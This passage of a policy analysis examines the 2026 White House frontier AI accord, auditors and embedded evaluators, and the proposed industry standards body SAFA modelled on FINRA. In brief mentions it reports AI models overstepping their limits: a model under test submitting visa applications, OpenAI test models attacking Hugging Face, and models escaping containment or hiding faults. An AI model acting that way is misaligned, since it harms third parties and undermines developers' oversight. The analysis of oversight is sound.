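Much depends on how independent the directors are. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can effectively choose who would sit on its committee. Independent directors can still embarrass a chief executive by resigning, but they are unlikely to stop a launch that the controlling shareholder is determined to make.

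### The promise to meet

The six companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards, according to Mascellino. This adds little for the Forum's members, which have met for that purpose since 2023, but it brings in Nvidia and xAI, which are not members. Three of the signatories are also planning a separate standards body that would certify auditors.

The president's signature does not protect these meetings from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, so an agreement among the six to delay their models would still carry considerable legal risk.

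### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said at the signing that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, chairs the Force. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the system of financial controls that the accord resembles. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

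The Force acted before holding a formal meeting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The Force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

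On October 15 the Force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes two pieces of work. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

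The reporting system could matter more than the accord's formal layers. In May, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that companies report near-misses through voluntary channels rather than to regulators, and jailbreaks would often count as near-misses. If companies use Michael's system, officials will be able to see patterns that no single developer can, such as the same containment fault in three laboratories.

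However, the Force has made no rule requiring them to use it. At its first meeting, it did not discuss new laws or regulations, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg. The president appointed its leaders, and the companies they watch are close to him. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The warning over the visa applications shows that the Force will criticise a signatory in public, but it has yet to show what it would do next.

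### The deadlines of December 3

The accord of September set no dates. On December 3 the Force's leaders met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening. It appears in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
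- By January 31, 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The dates make the promises easier to check. On January 1, for example, anyone can ask Nvidia for the name of its auditor. The last item is worded more weakly than the rest. Companies only "aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that misses that date has not clearly broken its promise.

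The order of the steps is also odd. An auditor who starts on December 31 could wait a month for the company to write the standards to be audited. The board committee could then meet the day those standards take effect, before the auditor has found anything to report. The order may only reflect haste, since the companies had four weeks to find auditors and few organisations can do the work.

Each company also writes its own minimum standards. One might require that models under test run only on computers without an internet connection, while another might allow the connection and use software to monitor it. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies met their standards, even though a model would be much more likely to escape from the second.

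### What nobody has fixed

*Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) pointed out that the accord names no auditors. The accord also does not define what qualifies an organisation to be one. Two very different kinds of organisation could apply. Large accounting firms know how to examine controls and have thousands of staff. One of them, EY, published advice on the accord for company boards in November, in Smith, Link and colleagues' *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026). EY sells audits, so it has a commercial interest in boards taking the subject seriously. Small research groups such as METR know far more about how models behave but have few people to spare.

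The choice of auditor affects what an audit can find. An accountant might confirm that the company logs every test, that a manager signs off on each log, and that the internal team reviews the logs on Fridays. A specialist in AI agents might instead spend the week trying to get a model out of the test network. Companies could call either one an independent external audit, and the first would be easier to pass.

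Neither the accord nor the timetable sets a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor in December, limit the first year's work to planning, and still meet every deadline set so far. The companies have not promised to publish the reports either. Under the accord, the reports go to the board committee, so directors get better information, but customers and the public learn only that the company has an auditor.

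The French lawyer Eric Barbry, speaking to AFP, asked who would punish companies that failed to comply and said that an audit would not stop incidents. But he also said that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" when demands for regulation are growing.

Other laws may supply some of the missing penalties. The FTC, whose chairman helps to run the Force, could treat a false claim about audits as deception. If the company sells shares, investors misled by the claim can also sue. The accord might also matter in ordinary lawsuits. OpenAI already faces a class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, under a California law against unauthorised access to computers, according to Duball. In a negligence case, the plaintiffs could cite the four layers as evidence of what a careful developer does. A developer that had all four could cite them in its defence, even if they had not worked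 very well.

### The assessors already inside

While the Force was setting up, two signatories made more detailed arrangements of their own. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. METR measures what models can do on their own. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which tries to explain what happens inside models.

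| | Auditors under the accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Not specified | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Not required | METR can publish | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Company's power over reports | Not specified | Can require narrow redactions; no veto | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

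Employee-level access is valuable because the assessor does not have to know in advance what to ask for. An assessor who can read internal discussions may learn that a team skipped a test, which a folder of test results would not show. Agreeing on a scope partly removes this advantage. For example, an assessor who agrees with OpenAI to study one model's tendency to deceive may never come across a security fault in the next model. Four assessors with different specialities can cover more together, as long as the gaps between their scopes are small.

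Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners work for the government, can demand any record, and stay whether or not the bank likes their findings, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and has much less power. But METR can publish its conclusions, while bank examiners' reports are confidential by law, so Anthropic's arrangement gives the public more information than bank supervision does. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

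Redactions can still remove a great deal, as they did from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. OpenAI can also request delays, and a report on a dangerous fault that appears three months after the model's release is of little use to a hospital that installed the model in the first week. Some delay can be justified, because publishing a fault before the company has repaired it would help attackers. Security researchers routinely accept delays for this reason, but they usually set a maximum beforehand so that the company cannot extend the delay indefinitely.

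Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, the same arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. METR is funded by donations and has historically taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI, is a business with outside investors. Anthropic became one of them in 2025, giving Goodfire a financial tie to one of OpenAI's closest rivals. OpenAI could cite that tie to dismiss an unwelcome report, though it gives Goodfire no obvious reason to be lenient.

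Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to count these organisations towards the December deadline, because the accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator". However, measuring how well a model can hack does not establish whether the company's alarms work.

### Should the accord become law?

In the accord's last paragraph, the signatories allow that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Among them, Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord a start, and Musk said the executives had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework".

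The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, gave the accord qualified approval. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There is a sound case for starting with self-regulation, because nobody has much experience of auditing containment systems, and a law written in 2026 might oblige companies to pay for the wrong tests for years. Six companies with six auditors will try several methods, and legislators could later adopt whichever found the most faults, provided the companies publish enough for someone to compare them.

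Critics think the incentives are wrong whatever the method. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because other people bear the effects of developers' unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned against putting "so much faith in self-policing", and said the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them.

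Some demands for binding rules resemble the accord but add an enforcer. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place dedicated examiners inside developers, as the federal government does at large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to monitor weapons production. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties. Agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for the examiners to apply, giving the examiners the common standard that the accord's auditors lack.

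Microsoft did not join the accord but asked for more than the signatories had promised. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to internal evaluation and assessment by qualified outsiders. It also calls for discussion of whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits. If most of the "frontier-defining" models came from other companies, as seems likely, the proposal would burden Microsoft less than it would the leading developers. Microsoft would still bear some of the burden through its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

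Amodei went furthest among the signatories. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block a training run that it judged too risky. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant for a situation in which AI does much of the research and a model could pass a hidden fault on to its successor before anyone has found it. It would give evaluators time to look for such faults. Amodei opposes a general pause.

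David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, called this plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow. The concern is reasonable because resident evaluators and compulsory risk assessments cost about as much for a company with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $50 billion, so they burden the smaller company more. The law would also add little cost for a company that already has METR staff in its offices.

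The waiting period fits the charge less well. It would bind the company with the strongest model first, and its competitors could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. A power to block training would also fall mainly on the leaders. Whether the law protected them would depend on its threshold. Rules that covered only frontier developers would not apply to a start-up until it became a serious competitor, but Sacks would have a much better case if the rules covered everyone with a large data centre.

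Sacks had welcomed the September accord, comparing the meeting to the 1944 Bretton Woods conference that reshaped the world economy. Yet the accord's chief author was the head of one of the companies it covers, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of capture than anything in Amodei's plan. The defence is that a voluntary accord cannot shut out start-ups because they don't have to follow it. That defence would no longer hold if Congress made the accord compulsory as written.

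Congress is not close to making the accord law. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Speaker Johnson said after the signing that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force, and that consensus was elusive. Passing the accord's text unchanged would also achieve little, because a law that required an external auditor without defining what the auditor must test or publish would still allow a useless audit.

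## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its financial model

On September 24, 2026, five days before the White House accord, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were setting up their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies based the design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. FINRA's power comes from a law that requires brokers to join and from supervision by a government agency, neither of which is part of the companies' plan.

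### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Under federal law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must be a member. Its roughly 3,200 member firms employ more than 600,000 registered brokers.

FINRA's members pay fees based on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume. These fees provide most of its annual income of more than $1 billion. FINRA drafts rules for its members, but it normally has to submit a rule to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before the rule can take effect. The SEC publishes the draft, takes comments, and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

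Suppose a firm's brokers trade retired customers' accounts far more often than makes sense, because each trade earns a commission. FINRA examines every member at least once every four years, and riskier ones every year. Its examiners can demand the firm's trading records and question its staff. If they find the excessive trading, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend the brokers or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a committee within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

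An expelled firm can't legally carry on its business with the public, so firms pay large fines to avoid expulsion. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers, which was the largest penalty FINRA had ordered at the time.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Duffy point out that the industry elects some members of FINRA's board, but public governors must outnumber industry representatives. They also report a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which public governors' outside interests change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. For example, a retired official could count as a public governor while also advising investment funds.

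### How well FINRA has done

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined the records of every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulatory penalty. Roughly a third of those were repeat offenders, and advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

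FINRA therefore leaves many known offenders in business. However, the study can't establish how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because nobody can observe the American brokerage industry without it. The researchers could do the study only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories in a free database called BrokerCheck, and nobody could do a similar study of AI developers.

FINRA's worst failures came at the edges of its authority. After the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford collapsed, a special committee of FINRA's board reviewed what its examiners had missed. Madoff stole from clients of his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to examine, although it did examine his brokerage. FINRA's predecessor had received several credible warnings about the certificates of deposit in Stanford's $7 billion fraud, but some staff doubted that the certificates counted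 as securities under their rules. The SEC, a government regulator with broader powers, also missed both frauds for years.

### The Hassabis framework

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The US standards body would be a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to compete with AI companies for researchers and pay for the computing power to run large tests.

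The framework would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates it regularly. A model that scores above certain thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body assesses the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other dangerous fields, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security is involved. For agents, it also looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
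4. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical weaknesses.
5. Once the assessment has proved reliable, passing it becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would replace outdated tests, perhaps every three months. Hassabis would also encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key employees and spend enough on safety research. Start-ups and universities would be exempt if their models stayed below the thresholds, while foreign and open-weight models above the thresholds could be covered.

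The proposal would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks grew quickly. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) focuses on this power, which none of the voluntary arrangements of 2023 and 2024 gave to an outside body. It is also the part of the proposal that most needs a law behind it, since an agreement between competitors to delay their products would be risky under the Sherman Act.

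The largest gap is that the review begins only when a developer is preparing to release a model. OpenAI models that were still in testing attacked Hugging Face in the same month that Hassabis published the framework, so a review 30 days before release would have come too late. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A body that could examine only models being prepared for release would have the same kind of blind spot that FINRA had with Madoff.

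### From a federal regulator to a private one

Three days after Hassabis published, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already considering something similar. According to the version published in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

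The Treasury's plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms and AI developers. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. AI developers wanted predictable rules after the government had put export controls on Anthropic's best models and made OpenAI change one of its models before release, measures both companies thought excessive. Under the plan, finance and technology companies would have had a larger role in setting safety standards together.

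The SEC was an odd choice. It supervises FINRA because it has regulated the sale of securities since 1934, but it has no special knowledge of AI and no general authority over it. In July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a public company. Claims Journal reported that it was unclear what role the SEC would have, how the regulator would be funded and what kinds of tests the regulator would use.

Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's framework, but others in the industry were hostile to the idea of a regulator. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that recounts The Information's reporting. Stan attributes the stall to a lack of support within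 the administration. Both explanations could be true, since Zuckerberg and Huang had access to the president.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. The three companies had already started private talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, and the fuller plan for SAFA came out nine days later.

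Five days later, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House accord, which creates no regulator. Duball said the next day that the United States would "stick to a self-regulatory framework".

### What SAFA would do

The reports of late September describe SAFA's planned work in some detail. 李 lists four tasks:

- support testing by third parties before developers deploy their models
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
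- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- set qualifications for independent auditors and the organisations they work for

These tasks address weaknesses in the earlier arrangements. For example, a common rule could require every safety framework to include conditions for stopping both development and deployment. Half of the published policies lacked these at the end of 2025. Qualifications for auditors would fill a gap in the accord.

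The accord's signatories will probably have to choose auditors before anyone has written the qualifications. They promised to hire their auditors by December 31, but the companies hope to start SAFA at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If SAFA later decides that an accounting firm needs specialists in AI agents, a company that has just signed a three-year contract with a firm without them will have a reason to argue for a lower standard.

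The companies have not decided whether SAFA will test models itself. Some members of the working group think CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to keep up, and they want to supplement its tests. They have not decided how to divide the testing or avoid duplicating it.

The working group has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The leadership candidates include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to 李, the group had not approached some of these people, and it was unclear whether all of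 them were still being considered.

Barnes and Christiano know as much about testing frontier models as almost anyone, but each would bring a conflict of interest. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI and might need SAFA's approval as an auditor. The OpenAI Foundation controls a company that SAFA would oversee. Qualified advisers without such ties would be hard to find in a field this small, so SAFA would need strict rules on who withdraws from which decisions.

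SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* reports that SAFA's standards would be voluntary and that membership was still under discussion. The companies did not expect the first assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the three founders will write standards their competitors can't easily meet. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum worried instead that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about risk by creating an institution, whether or not it solves the problem.

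### FINRA and its imitations compared

| | FINRA | Hassabis's framework | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary, later required for US release | Voluntary standards; membership undecided |
| Supervising agency | SEC | Federal oversight; agency not named | None |
| Funding | Fees from about 3,200 firms | Mostly industry | Not disclosed |
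| Government approval of rules | Required in most cases | Not specified | None |
| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Third parties; SAFA's own role undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | None at first; later, no US release without a pass | Not announced |
| Board | Majority of public governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |

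The first two rows matter most because FINRA's other powers depend on them. Suppose SAFA finds that a member skipped a required test and orders it to hold back a new model for a month. The delay would cost the company $400 million in lost sales, while leaving SAFA would cost perhaps $100 million in damaged reputation. A company that cares only about money would leave. A voluntary body can't impose a penalty much larger than the value of membership, so its power is weakest when a lot is at stake.

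Funding adds to the problem. A brokerage firm that dislikes FINRA's decisions can't stop paying its fees without closing its business, and those fees are only a small part of FINRA's income. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares of SAFA's budget, any one of them could remove a third of it by leaving, and SAFA's staff would know this whenever they had to rule against a founder.

Brokers' self-regulation also began as a voluntary arrangement. In 1938 Congress authorised associations of securities dealers, which firms could legally decline to join. But Congress let the association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so most firms found it expensive to stay out. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all of them in 1983, 45 years later. Hassabis expects the change from voluntary to required testing to "quickly follow" once the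 tests prove effective. The brokers' history suggests that the change could take much longer, and even their voluntary stage relied on a law that gave firms a financial reason to join.

If SAFA's members copied the brokers' early method by agreeing not to sell cloud computing to a developer that stayed outside, the developer could sue them under antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. The Court later protected some rules of exchanges and dealers from antitrust suits because the SEC supervised them closely, so a supervising agency can protect a self-regulatory body as well as the public.

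It also gives the accused firm somewhere to appeal. In a 2024 case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Constitution limits how much of its power the government can give to a private body. If a private AI body could keep a model off the American market, as Hassabis proposes for the later stage, a government agency would need the authority to overrule it, and Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law.

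Without a supervisor, SAFA's members could also weaken a rule whenever it became inconvenient. A rival plan, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), explicitly guards against this by barring its federal regulator from letting standards fall below a level it had already set. The regulator would draw on industry practice, the government's technical work and independent research. The government could intervene in an imminent emergency that the existing standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review.

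### Five problems that FINRA doesn't solve

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published their article on July 23, when the White House still seemed likely to support a supervised body. They thought the FINRA model could be reasonable, but that five design problems would decide whether it worked. SAFA has all five problems and has lost the government backing that might have eased some of them.

**Independence.** Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose customers were the issuers of the bonds they rated. They think that a board with a public majority is not enough, and propose dividing the work between three groups with separate money:

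- Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would receive no money from AI companies.
- Shared infrastructure, such as the software for running tests, would be paid for by industry, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that publishes AI benchmarks.
- Evaluations would go to institutions with a record of public service. The RAND Corporation could supply expertise in national security and classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology expertise in civil rights. Together they would coordinate the evaluators who already work in governments, nonprofits and universities.

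Suppose the first group decides that a model must not help a novice culture a dangerous virus. Engineers paid by the companies would build a secure system that can run the same biology test on any model. An independent evaluator would use the system and report the result. The companies would pay for the expensive equipment but would not decide what counts as a pass.

Neutral funding would be hard to find. Philanthropists interested in AI safety often have ties to the developers. Jaan Tallinn, for example, helped to pay for the Forum's AI Safety Fund and was also an early investor in Anthropic. Public funding is the obvious alternative, but the White House or Congress could then threaten the budget. Writing specifications should cost much less than running the tests, so a modest endowment might cover that work.

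An AI standards body would handle information more sensitive to national security than the trading records and customer complaints that FINRA's examiners review. Its evaluators might discover that a model can shut down a power station, and that finding would itself be dangerous. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a very valuable target for spies.

Nguyen and colleagues want rules for secrecy set before any findings are classified, because they warn that officials will otherwise tend to classify more and more. They propose three levels of disclosure. In the power station case, the public might learn that the model had received the worst rating for cyberattacks, the developer would receive the confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see the details of the attack. A small group of people with security clearances would pass on intelligence about real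 threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. SAFA can't create this arrangement alone, since only the government can grant clearances.

European and Asian governments have little reason to let an American body funded by American companies judge the models their citizens use. The public may also distrust an evaluator that tests for hacking and weapons but ignores effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. The proposed way to build legitimacy is to reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and to protect a budget for assessing effects on people's rights.

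SAFA's reported candidates include former officials from both American parties, which might help it in Washington but won't help it much in Brussels. None of its four planned tasks involves assessing jobs or inequality, so it should not expect its approval to reassure people whose main worry is losing their job. Leaving those subjects out is defensible, because a small new organisation could easily take on too much and testing for bioweapons has little in common with studying unemployment.

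Evaluators now depend on each company's permission, usually for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A company that dislikes a report can delay inviting the evaluator back. Nguyen and colleagues propose contracts lasting several years that would commit each company to provide both funding and access to its models, internal as well as released, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

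They would also try to turn evaluation into a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for service and rules on conflicts of interest. Otherwise young researchers will treat a job at the standards body as a step towards a better-paid one at a developer, and may be careful not to offend a future employer.

Tests become too easy as models improve, evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may be out of date within months because the developer has changed the model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of certifying a model at a single point in time. They also recommend that the body state plainly that its early results are provisional.

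This is honest advice, but a company could hold a process certificate while still deciding for itself how much danger is acceptable, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001. A new body would have to monitor what models do after release and be willing to suspend a certificate when the results got worse. FINRA can suspend brokers, but SAFA's founders have not announced whether it will have a similar power.

### The case for going ahead anyway

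The companies can reasonably reply that they asked for something stronger. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that the federal government should build on existing pledges, government testing and state laws. Stan reports that the three companies also wanted federal oversight of the standards body at first. Without SAFA, there may therefore be no common standard in 2027.

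A private body could start quickly, change a test within weeks and ask the developers' own engineers why a safeguard failed. If it writes a good incident-reporting rule, Congress can later copy it into law, and companies that have followed the rule for a year will have a harder time calling it unworkable. Common rules would also reduce the disadvantage of being careful, at least among members. A company is more willing to spend a month on testing if its two closest rivals have promised to do the same.

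Some outsiders prefer a private body because they worry about political control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. In this view, developers already have internal safety systems and need someone independent to set the standard and check them. The worry about political control is well founded. In 2026 the government renamed its testing centre, removed details of its agreements from a website and kept its testing framework secret. FINRA has some independence from the president because its staff are not federal employees and its fees don't pass through Congress.

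SAFA would be independent of the White House but not of the AI companies. The financial precedent also supports a smaller role for SAFA than its founders seem to have in mind. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that self-regulatory organisations can do limited jobs but argues that they can't replace public oversight. FINRA, for example, regulates brokers, but the SEC, state regulators and criminal prosecutors still pursue them too.

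The companies could answer much of the criticism before SAFA opens. They could give outsiders a majority on the board, commit five years of funding that they cannot withdraw, and publish the name of any member that fails an assessment or leaves. These steps require no new law, but the companies would have to give up some control, so their willingness to take them is a fair test of how independent they want SAFA to be.

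### Calls for an international body

An American body would write rules for products used worldwide. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, leaders discussed common standards with the heads of several AI companies, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Sam Altman raised the idea of an international forum. Amodei preferred rules closer to those of the US aviation regulator, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. SiliconANGLE noted that enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant or examine an aircraft, but they can see little of what a company trains inside a data centre.

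Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* addresses the choice facing other governments. They will lack much of the technical knowledge they need if they refuse the companies' help, but accepting a voluntary system will leave them dependent on companies that mostly answer to Washington.

In late September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. A day later, according to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that frontier AI needed national and international standards. OpenAI has also asked the US government to lead work on global standards for AI systems that improve themselves. These positions are compatible with SAFA if its standards are a first draft for governments to revise, but harder to reconcile with it if SAFA remains the final authority, since no foreign government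 would have a role in it.

Britain has been more cautious. In October, the AI Security Institute said it would work with developers on best practice that might later inform formal standards, and that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute has an advantage over SAFA because it has tested frontier models for three years and doesn't depend on their developers for its budget.

OpenAI supports a second route through a separate organisation, the Appia Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into detailed criteria that outside assessors can apply to models, infrastructure and applications. The hope is that a regulator in Tokyo could understand and reuse an assessment done in London. Appia could give assessors shared criteria, but somebody would still have to decide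 how much risk is acceptable.

### A stock exchange's alternative

Another proposal that draws on finance came from the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange that opened in 2020 for companies willing to adopt long-term policies. In December 2026, it filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

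This approach has some of the oversight and enforcement that SAFA lacks. Exchanges are self-regulatory organisations under the same law as FINRA, so the SEC must approve their rules and can act if they fail to enforce them. A listed company that refused the annual examination could ultimately lose its listing. The approach would also require public reports, which the White House accord does not.

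However, few companies have chosen to list on the Long-Term Stock Exchange, and a developer that disliked the examination could list on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange instead. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public in 2026, but a listing rule would affect either company only if it chose the Long-Term Stock Exchange or the larger exchanges adopted similar rules.

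The SEC could remove the choice by requiring every exchange to have the same standard. It did this for audit committees in 2003, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required. Without a similar instruction from Congress, a court might strike down an AI rule. In 2024, a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's rule on the diversity of company boards, which the SEC had approved, because it had too little to do with the purposes of securities law. The Long-Term Stock Exchange would have a better argument, since a serious AI accident could cost shareholders a lot of money. But that argument covers only harm to investors, and much of the damage from a frontier model could fall on people who own no shares in the company.

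## How self-regulation worked in nuclear power, chemicals and credit rating

American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers have policed themselves since the 1980s. Reactors became much safer over that time, while self-regulation in the chemical industry seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. Bond issuers have paid private agencies to rate their bonds since the 1970s, and these agencies gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities that later collapsed.

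### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to set and police its own standards too. That December, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

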